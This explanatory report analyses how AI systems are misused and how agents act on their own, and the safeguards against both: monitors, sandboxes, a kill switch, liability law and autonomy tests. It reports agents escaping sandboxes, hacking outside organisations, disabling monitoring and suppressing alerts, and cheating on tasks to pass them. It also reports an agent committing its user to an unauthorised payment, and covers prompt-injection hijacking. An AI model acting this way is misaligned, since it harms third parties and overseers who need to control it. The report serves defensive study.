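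A standard classifier could barely tell the parts of a harmful task from the parts of a harmless one. Given a random request from each, it rated the harmful one as more suspicious 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to 76%. Even a better classifier would miss some attacks, because the request itself often contains no evidence of harm. A fraudster's request to translate an appeal for earthquake victims could be word for word the same as an honest charity's.

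Brown and colleagues therefore tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. With a larger model as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86. With the smaller classifier, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, which suggests that the judge must be fairly capable to work out how the parts fit together. Attackers who hid their requests among many harmless ones could still cause a lot of false alarms.

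False alarms matter because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a company's million users are attackers, and a monitor considerably better than this one catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It would flag about 20,000 innocent people, or 250 for every attacker it caught. A company could use such a monitor to choose accounts for closer review, but not to ban people automatically.

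The monitor also needs all of an attacker's requests to come from one account. Identity checks make it harder to open new accounts, and they help deter crime because a verified name gives the police a suspect. They fail when attackers use somebody else's access, which the operators of the agent that Symantec captured planned to do. They also fail when a person divides the work among several companies or runs part of it on their own computer, because no company has the whole record.

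A delegated operation can be easier to detect than human-directed assembly, where the plan may exist only in a person's head. The agent has to be given the goal, so the goal, the plan and the results may all appear in one long record, as they did in the transcripts from Operation Snowball. A company that hosts the model can search that record for signs of an attack.

Refusals can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused its requests during its investigation. In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, Bailey (2026) concludes that defenders need more capable open-weight models that they can run themselves. Attackers could download those models too, so giving verified defenders access to less restricted commercial models seems a safer first step. However, this would not help a company that cannot send its data to an outside provider.

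### Keeping an agent within its task

Vetting users does not help when an agent misbehaves on an innocent task. Developers have to change what the agent tends to do or limit what it can access.

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders, programs that score a model's work in training, to cover how an agent finished a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the earlier calculation, admitting failure scored 0 and success scored 1. If stopping honestly instead scores *s*, and there is no penalty for getting caught, cheating is worthwhile only when its chance of success is greater than *s*. At *s* = 0.5, a cheat with a 30% chance of success is no longer worthwhile.

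But an agent with a 40% chance of solving a hard task honestly would then also score better by stopping. The graders therefore have to know which tasks are impossible, and developers often do not know this. For example, the 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face attack may still have had solutions.

OpenAI also advises against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If graders punished suspicious reasoning, a model might learn to hide it, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

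Training for good conduct can also stop some delegated operations, because an agent that recognises a crime may refuse to take part. It does little when a person combines the work of separate AI tools, because each model may be given too little of the crime to recognise it.

Narrow permissions limit the damage when training fails. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default limits on Codex, the company's coding agent. The agent's commands can change files in the project folder but cannot use the network, so they can't upload stolen data directly. Because ordinary programming tools depend on files outside the project, the commands can also read most other files on the computer, some of which may contain passwords or access keys. An agent could also put harmful code in the project that another program later runs outside the sandbox. Tighter limits would block more harmful actions,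 but also more legitimate work.

An AI agent's permissions have to cover the commitments it makes as well as its use of files and money. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay this and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A spending limit would not have prevented this, because the agent had only sent messages, but requiring the man's approval before it sent any commitment would have.

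Isolation cuts an agent off from outside systems, but one overlooked connection can undo it. In July, OpenAI's agents had no general internet access, but they could reach a shared, internet-connected service for installing software. They exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and agents got online through it again the same day.

Anthropic's isolation failed more simply, because a misconfiguration left some of its hacking tests connected to the internet, although the company had told its models that they had no access. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue* that the models got into the production systems of three organisations. Anthropic discovered this only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its records, and two of the three organisations had not noticed.

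OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes its current approach. Models have no live internet access during frontier training, and several layers of isolation separate them from other systems. OpenAI also monitors their behaviour and reviews safety before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The layers help most if they do not share a weakness, since the agents in July succeeded by linking several flaws.

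### Noticing and halting

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages, which reduces the computing it needs. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which read the agent's actions and reasoning and can alert a person. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

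When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed misbehaviour by agents that staff were using. It found that the system caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be minor. Both tests favoured the system, because OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong and had improved its monitors with that in mind.

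An incident in September is better evidence. During training, a model used a configuration error to reach the live internet. Isolation had failed again, but this time the monitoring system flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training was still running.

Monitoring fails if an agent can switch it off. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to a lawsuit by California's attorney general described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI now recommends in its guidelines that agents' logs be kept in storage that nobody can edit. Such logs do not prevent an attack, but they let investigators reconstruct one. Hugging Face could only partly reconstruct the attack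 it suffered from its own side.

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Every time a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If someone withdraws permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that if Control Room breaks down, all requests are denied, so an agent could not free itself by crashing the system. The check is also outside the research code, which changes too often to be a safe place for it.

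The 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions over about four days, an average of one every 20 seconds. At that pace, agents could take about 90 actions during the half-hour and two more during the 35 seconds. Faster decisions would therefore help much more than a faster switch. OpenAI says it wants to automate shutdowns for severe cases.

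CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's other software may keep running after the model stops. A program an agent already installed on another company's server would presumably keep running too. OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room or how many of those uses were false alarms.

Each research job that runs agents must also have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Engineers use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI. An approved safety case for AI is therefore a sign that someone has considered the risks, but it gives weaker assurance than one for an aircraft.

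All these measures work only if the operator wants to control the agent. The criminal behind Operation Snowball had no reason to restrict an agent's permissions, except to keep it working on the intended targets.

### Protecting the target

Some defences work even if nobody knows who or what is attacking. A software update that repairs a flaw stops a person, a delegated agent or a runaway agent from exploiting it, and cancelling stolen login details stops any of them from using those details. The agents in July found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, which they could not have used if the owners or Hugging Face had cancelled them first.

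Installing such repairs promptly matters more than it used to, because systems like exploit_agent can quickly turn a published fix into an attack. Releasing an update can therefore put people who delay installing it in greater danger.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening does not depend on whether a person or an AI system designed the sequence. Orders placed with companies that do not screen are missed, and comparison with known sequences works less well for new designs. Anyone who wants to make a dangerous organism also needs materials and a laboratory, so there are more places to stop them than in a cyberattack.

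Banks can hold payments to a new account while they check who owns it, which could expose the fraudster's fake relief charity. The check would work equally well if an agent had set up the charity for the fraudster. But it would not catch the honest charity whose agent invented endorsements, because that charity is real and receives the money. Only checking the charity's appeals would help in that case.

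### Who pays when nobody ordered the attack?

Criminal law is well suited to attacks that a person orders. Most ordinary US criminal statutes require that the defendant acted knowingly, which, according to Just Security, means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. A fraudster who tells an agent to collect money for a fake charity meets that test, even if they don't know how the agent does it. In June 2026, an executive order directed the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers.

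The law applies less clearly to the July incidents, in which nobody ordered an attack. Cohen and colleagues, who are lawyers, point out that the main US hacking law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet. However, the access must be intentional even if the damage is only reckless. A prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face's systems, which is hard if it meant its agents to stay inside a test.

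Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction. He had released it onto a network deliberately, so the case is a closer precedent for a criminal who starts an agent and walks away than for an AI system acting on its own. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system caused the intrusion. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain's main hacking law, which dates from 1990, and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a harmful system should be a crime.

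Victims can also sue for compensation, but there is dispute over how careful a company has to be. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, while under strict liability it pays for the harm however careful it was. Suppose a $1 million monitoring system reduces the chance of a $50 million accident from 5% to 1%. The system prevents $2 million of harm on average, so a company that leaves it out may well be negligent. If the company installs it and the accident happens anyway, the company probably owes nothing under negligence but the full $50 million under strict liability. Strict liability therefore also gives the company a reason to consider whether the test is worth running.

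An article in Tech Policy Press argues for strict liability because advanced AI, like activities the law already treats as "ultrahazardous", creates risks that no precaution can fully remove. Victims could then recover damages from either the company hosting a model or the one using it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to go that far if they see AI as socially useful. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security, although negligence is harder to prove while the industry has few settled standards of reasonable care.

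On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking state unfair competition law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. The state calls the attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Anthropic's three break-ins partly support this reply, but they do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

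California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices in question. The state also seeks $2,500 for each violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). Even if a court counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions as a violation, the penalties would total $44 million, so the ordered changes would probably affect OpenAI more.

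Yao proposes dividing responsibility in a way that closely matches the threat models. If a person controls each step, the AI is a tool, and ordinary rules on defective products apply. If a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the methods, courts can ask who controlled what, as they do when somebody hires a contractor. If the agent goes beyond anything its user agreed to, Yao compares it to an employee who leaves the job to pursue their own project, and also invokes product liability, which falls on the maker.

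Courts would use the record of the interaction to find where the agent departed from its assigned task. In the Davos case, the man had authorised the agent to seek access to the event but not to commit him to a large payment. Reliable logs would therefore help settle who is liable as well as detect attacks. Victims may still struggle to get the logs, because the company they are suing often holds them.

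Under a California law called AB 316, a company can no longer escape liability just by arguing that its AI acted on its own. From December 2026, a European Union (EU) directive will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

### Rules written before agents

Liability applies after harm occurs, whereas regulation can require precautions beforehand. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the EU's AI Act is poorly suited to agents because lawmakers designed it for more predictable products. The act assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. But an agent can take on new tools and change its plans as it works. Different companies may make its model, build its scaffold and run it, and perhaps none of them has enough information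 to prevent harm.

Most of the act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category based largely on intended use. An agent that organises parties would probably not qualify, even if it deceived sponsors. The act also requires human oversight, which is hard to reconcile with a product designed to work unsupervised. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the act does little to address malicious misuse, but that the voluntary code for general-purpose models requires extensive precautions against it. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

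Reporting rules also have gaps. Bailey writes that the frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York would not have required a report of the July attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the incident shows why information-sharing requirements should be stronger. OpenAI staff had seen agents getting around internet restrictions in May, so earlier reports could have helped Hugging Face. According to Lawfare, a proposed US law would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their AI systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

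### When anyone can run the model

Open-weight models remove most of the safeguards that depend on the developer, because users can undo the safety training, leave out the classifiers and run the model unmonitored. Responsibility is also harder to assign. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open-weight model and runs it on another company's servers, and asks which of them should pay for the harm the agent does.

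An honest business that uses an open-weight model can still restrict its agent's permissions, keep logs and shut it down, so open-weight models weaken protection against misuse more than protection against accidents. OpenAI expects these models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Protection against criminals who use them will depend mainly on the targets' own defences and on the police.

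| Safeguard | Human-directed assembly | Delegated operation | Autonomous agency | If the model is open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | Weak if a skilled person fills the gaps | Moderate | Moderate | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
| Restricting access | Delays use of the best tools | Delays use of the best agents | Does not stop incidents inside the developer | Impossible after release |
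| Refusals and classifiers | Miss harmless-looking parts | Can catch a stated criminal goal | Can block some harmful steps | Users can remove them |
| Identity checks and account monitoring | Help if one account holds enough of the work | Help more, since one record may hold the whole plan | Monitoring helps; identity checks do not | Fail on private machines |
| Training for good conduct | Little effect | Agent may refuse | Reduces harmful choices | Users can undo it |
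| Narrow permissions and isolation | Little effect | Criminal controls the settings | Strong if there are no gaps | Work if the operator wants them |
| Logging and the power to halt | Provider can close accounts | Provider can stop the agent | Strong if someone notices in time | Only whoever runs the model can use them |
| Patching and cancelling stolen logins | Effective if prompt | Effective if prompt | Effective if prompt | Unaffected |
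| DNA screening | Works at companies that screen | Works at companies that screen | Works at companies that screen | Unaffected |
| Payment checks | Can expose fake recipients | Can expose fake recipients | Miss an honest owner's account | Unaffected |
| Criminal punishment | Deters the person | Deters the person, if police can find them | Uncertain when nobody intended the attack | Still applies to people |
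| Civil liability | Mainly on the person | Person, and perhaps the companies involved | Mainly on the developer or deployer | Harder to assign |

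## Where does the boundary between the two blur?

The choice of safeguard depends on who is steering an operation, which is sometimes hard to tell. A criminal who occasionally types "Go on" is still involved but leaves the planning to the AI. Three questions can help in such cases: whether the person or the AI would adapt if circumstances changed, what role the person has, and what would continue if the person stopped replying.

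### Three tests

The adaptation test comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In the simplest example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Heading right gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.70, and heading left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone changes *q* to 0.1, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that learns of the change will head left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

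Suppose banks start blocking card payments to the fraudster's fake relief charity. A translation model will keep translating the same appeals, so the fraudster has to look for another way to collect money. An AI agent might look for one itself while the fraudster sleeps. In a case between these two, the fraudster would notice the problem and the agent would solve it, so adapting would take both of them.

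The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. A thermostat alone would not adapt if its heater were turned into a cooler, but the thermostat and its designer together would, because the designer would have built it differently. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but not the trained model it produces. Today's AI agents usually run on models that no longer learn, but many would probably pass the test on their own, because they read the results of their actions and can change their plans within a run.

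The method groups decisions by the goal they serve, so when a person and a robot share a goal, it wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. A fraudster and an obedient AI agent also share a goal, so although the method could show that the AI agent's choices adapt, it could not identify the two as separate decision-makers.

The role test uses five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each named after the user's role. An operator makes the plan and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, and an approver steps in only to clear an obstacle or sign off on an important action. An observer can only watch and press an emergency off-switch. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability, so even a very capable agent has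 little autonomy if it has to ask before every action.

The silence test is whether a scheme continues after the person running it stops replying. The fraud that used separate translation, image and voice models would stop. If the fraudster had delegated it to an agent, appeals would keep going out until the computing budget ran out or somebody shut the agent down. Investigators can often apply the test using only the times of messages and actions. The length of the silence matters, though, because a scheme can run unattended for hours and still depend on a person. The fake veteran's channel kept posting for nine hours while he slept, but he still had to ask Gemini to move his server.

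The table applies the tests to six hard cases.

| Case | What would adapt? | The person's role | If the person stopped replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who only says "Go on" | The agent, and the operator when setting limits | Approver | Stops if the agent waits for a reply |
| Fixed plan that runs without its author | Only the author, before the start | Observer | Continues |
| Approver who does not understand the steps | The agent, and seldom the person | Approver | Stops at the next request |
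| General agent that calls specialist models | The general agent | Often observer | Continues if the agent needs no approval |
| Agent hijacked by a third party's text | The agent, and the attacker between attempts | No role for the attacker | Usually continues |
| Agent that picks its own target | The agent | Observer | Continues |

### Replies that carry little direction

The operator of Operation Snowball sometimes typed only "Go on". A program that typed "Go on" every hour could keep such an attack running, even though the attack looks human-directed because it stops when the operator falls silent. A better version of the silence test is to ask what would change if a program that always agrees replaced the person. With such a program in Operation Snowball, the agent might have attacked the three machines that the operator excluded, and nobody would have typed "Stop".

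Feng and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests. An agent that needs only a simple "yes" before earning money poses similar risks to one that can earn money by itself, even though the second may look more dangerous.

Short messages do not prove that a person is inattentive or unskilled. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In typical sessions, each message from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Long conversations can also contain little direction. One AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the replies were mostly "yes", "no" or requests to fix whatever had failed.

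A person who approves steps without understanding them is a harder case, because the person seems to be in control under both the role test and the silence test. The adaptation test is whether the person would answer differently if the step were harmful. Anthropic ran a close version of this test, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). During a coding study, 1,053 paid testers received a series of requests to approve commands, and the researchers replaced one command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

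So for most of these testers, approval did not depend on what the command would do. They might have taken more care with their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change that replaces most approvals with an automated check. Still, the drop during sessions is hard to explain unless people were paying less attention.

These testers would presumably have refused if someone had explained the danger, so they could adapt but lacked the information or attention to do so. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of 290 reports about how agents handle files. The requests show a command but not its effects, so someone who approves running a program also approves whatever is inside it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that to give meaningful approval, a person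 would have to judge each step as an expert, foresee its consequences and keep track of the agent's whole plan.

Expertise does not guarantee this kind of attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than the rest, perhaps because heavy users approve more and encounter more incidents.

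Confidence is a poor sign of understanding too. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which passed the visible checks. The fault remained in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 the participant was confident the program met the requirements. People spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the fault, so time spent checking was a better sign of supervision than confidence.

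Someone who approves steps carelessly may still direct the plan. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Part of this difference is because most individual actions are probably harmless. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A criminal who chooses every target and approves every command unread is therefore still doing some of the decomposition, but if they also approve the plan unread, they have effectively delegated the operation.

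### Plans that run without their author

A self-copying program like the one in *United States v. Morris* passes the silence test because it runs without further input from its author, who at most observes it. But a fixed program does not make a new plan when the old one fails, so any adapting is done by the person who wrote it. Running unattended is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is doing the planning.

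The playbooks in the cloud intrusion that Google described are closer to the middle, because they set out the steps in advance but left the agents to correct errors. The role test doesn't capture this division because it covers only what the user does once the agent is running. An investigator would need to compare the playbooks with the agents' actions to find where the agents departed from them.

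An agent can also take the person's place in assembling specialist tools. In biology, a general agent could send a design problem to a specialist model, discard the weak candidates and try again, although someone would still have to do the laboratory work. The specialist model would do the same narrow job as when a person directs it. Feng and colleagues allow for this by counting an AI system as a user. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot consults an agent with specialised medical knowledge. The person might be only an observer of a general agent, while that agent is the operator of several specialist models.

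The number of agents in such a system depends on how much detail the model of it includes. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system in which one part chooses actions and another predicts how well each will turn out. Under their method, the system counts as two agents if the model includes both parts' decisions, and as one if it leaves out the internal details. A defender most needs to know which part would find another route if a tool failed. If that is the general agent, shutting it down would stop the whole system, whereas blocking one specialist model might only make the agent switch to another.

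Stein argues that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, since the same tools can serve an agent that asks before every step or one that completes many steps from a single instruction. Specialist tools for agents already exist, including one for biomedical research questions. Stein also found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new software packages that supplied tools to agents in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. This makes a shortage of suitable tools a weaker limit on what agents can assemble, though it does not show that agents chose which tools to build.

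### When the user is not the one steering

An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that it reads, a technique called indirect prompt injection. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how these instructions can first corrupt an agent's reasoning and then lead to harmful actions. The agent may use permissions that its owner gave it for honest work, and harmful instructions can spread from one agent to others. As Stein points out, a hijacked agent can act only through the tools it has, so one that can read messages but not send money cannot empty a bank account.

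The role test cannot classify this attacker, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. The silence test does not help much either, because the owner may already be silent and the attacker does not need to stay in contact once the text is in place. Asking who wants the harm gives a clearer answer. The attacker wants it and the agent plans and carries it out, so this is usually a delegated operation run on somebody else's agent. Vetting the agent's owner would be as useless as vetting the honest charity owner, but checks on what the agent reads and does can help.

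In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 hijacking attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the models' automated check on. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review and 19% of the time without it. The attacks were new to every model in the test, but Trajectory Labs had developed them against an older Claude model. An attacker who could develop attacks against the current models might succeed more often.

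When an agent picks its own target during an assigned task, as in the Hugging Face incident, all three tests place it at the autonomous end. Kenton and colleagues' method can show whether the target was an end or a means. Experimenters would remove what the agent gains from the target and see whether it still pursues it. For instance, they could tell the agents that the scorer would accept any correct string. If the agents then stopped pursuing Hugging Face, the attack had been only a means of passing the test.

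The tests would give the same results for a criminal's unattended agent that chose its own victims, because they measure who controls the actions rather than who wants the harm.

### Is autonomy a continuum?

These cases support the argument that autonomy is a continuum and that dividing it in two is misleading. Suppose the fraudster writes every appeal in January, lets an agent choose the pictures in February, approves only its weekly plans in March, and by summer reads only a monthly total. No single change turns the tool into an autonomous system. A two-way split may also hide part of what went wrong. If the fraudster tells the agent to keep the scheme secret, and the agent decides to have a suspicious donor's phone cut off, the harm comes from both the fraudster's instruction and the agent's choice of method. Classifying it as only misuse or only an AI acting on its own leaves out one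 of those causes.

Engineers have long used graded scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng and colleagues' five roles, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. But finer grades can be harder to apply. Wu and colleagues first used the five roles in their survey, then replaced them with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work because people in the pilot found the roles difficult and slow to interpret.

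A single scale also can't capture everything that matters. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares scales that rank agents by the tasks they perform, by the AI's role and by the user's role, and the same agent could score differently on each. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses one five-level scale for how independently a system works and another for what it can perceive and affect. An agent that runs unsupervised but can only do arithmetic ranks high on the first scale and low on the second.

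*Mind The Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) rejects the continuum. It argues that autonomy is a change of structure, from a model that answers once to one that runs in a loop. It also warns that rules covering only the highest levels of autonomy would exempt agents that already have tools and run this way. The loop does separate agents from simple tools, and it matters because a model without one cannot correct its own mistakes. But most of the hard cases here already involve a loop, and people differ greatly in how much they direct it, so the loop cannot distinguish a closely supervised agent from one that runs alone for a month.

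The two ends of a continuum can also need different remedies. Prosecution can deter a fraudster who plans every step, but when an agent goes wrong on a legitimate task, isolation and a quick way to halt the agent help more. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) warns that without grades of autonomy, rules may treat very different agents alike, creating unnecessary barriers for some and dangerous gaps for others. Feng and colleagues likewise suggest testing the most autonomous agents on long-term planning and the others on when and how they ask for feedback.

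This reply justifies using the two threat models as guides to safeguards, but not forcing every operation into one of them. Cases in the middle usually need safeguards from both models. The continuum argument also applies more to planning than to who wants the harm. For example, the fraudster who handed over more of the work each month wanted to cheat donors throughout.

### How direction becomes delegation

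Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows honest users making a similar shift. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

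Anthropic attributes both patterns to experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. They might also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions, so the comparison may overstate how much individual users change. The patterns could also differ outside software work, where mistakes are often harder to notice.

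Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic attributes part of it to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. It also concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. If so, a person could delegate much more of an operation without waiting for a better model.

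Anthropic describes an agent's autonomy as depending jointly on the model, the user and the product. The model can reduce it by stopping to ask a question, which Claude Code did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The product can change it through default settings. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. A user who had never changed the settings could therefore go from approving each action to mostly watching, without deciding to trust the agent more. The change can also reverse within a session, because the software goes back to asking for approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total.

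Criminals may hand over control more slowly because a mistake could expose them, or faster if they do not care about harming their victims. Either way, a single label for the whole operation can be wrong for part of it. The fraudster who wrote every appeal in January was just observing by summer, and a provider that reviewed the account only in January would have missed the change.

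## Would AI be safer if it were built only as tools that people direct?

One proposal for preventing both crimes that people delegate to AI agents and accidents like the Hugging Face attack is to build only tools, which give answers and leave people to act on them. A fraudster cannot hand a scheme over to an agent if nobody has built any agents. Supporters have put forward several versions of the proposal since 2012, and they disagree about how much to forbid.

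### The original case and the reply

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gave the best-known early version of the argument for building AI only as tools. Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the Singularity Institute was a charity that hoped to design a superhuman AI that would be "Friendly" to people. Karnofsky put the chance that such an AI would lead to disaster above 90%, even if 100 experts had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can correct them along the way.

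The alternative was something like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky says that tools and agents both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given the data *D*. A tool then reports *A* and explains the calculation, whereas an agent carries *A* out. Karnofsky assumes that programmers can separate the calculation from the action, that a program which only reports has no reason to deceive anyone, and that its reports would still be extremely useful. Karnofsky concludes that powerful AI should run as a tool by default. In the charity example, a tool might still have drafted the false endorsement, but the owner could have noticed it before sending the appeal.

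Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that people often cannot check a powerful tool's advice. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, nobody can tell from the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could require explanations that people can understand, but the tool would then need a way to choose among them. If it scores explanations by how well things turn out for the user, a false explanation that leads to a good result can score higher than a true one.

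Karnofsky's premise about deception therefore holds only if nobody scores the tool's answers by their effects. Today's chatbots do not meet that condition, because developers train them partly on how people rate their answers, which encourages sycophancy. The worry about checking also has some support, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study often missed faults. Copying a tool's code without reading it is no safer than approving an agent's actions that way. But some advice is easier to test than to understand. For example, a laboratory can make a proposed protein and see whether it works.

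*Tools want to become agents* points out another difficulty. If someone asks a tool for the best plan for reaching a goal, the plan should make good use of everything that person has, including the tool, so the tool may recommend that the user let it act as an agent. It needs no hidden motive to do so, and the user can still decline.

### Services instead of one general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that even superhuman AI could consist of many services, such as translation or spacecraft design. Drexler reasons that people value AI for what it does for them, that no single service needs every ability, and that AI can help develop whatever new services people want. Developers can also test the components separately and have independent systems criticise each other's proposals. Drexler concludes that a general agent with open-ended goals offers "no compelling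 value" that services could not provide more safely.

Drexler's services include agents with limited tasks, so the proposal would not forbid all agents. Drexler also concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, that advanced services could help bad actors, and that somebody will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it.

Companies now sell AI as services, as Drexler expected, but many of those services run on the same few general-purpose models. A model that translates letters can also run a month-long operation if someone changes the scaffold. This weakens the claim that people have little reason to build general agents, since much of the work of building them is already done.

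### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed an AI system designed to remain a tool. They argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world to escape human control. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only answer questions. They also argue it could help with research and check the actions of agents that other people build. They conclude that developers should pursue it instead of general-purpose agents.

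The system would generate theories that explain its data, then use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. It would weight each theory by how well it fits the data and by how short it is. If the weight halves with every extra bit of length, a theory that is 10 bits shorter than a rival that fits the data equally well gets 1,024 times the weight. The system would keep several theories at once to avoid becoming overconfident in one.

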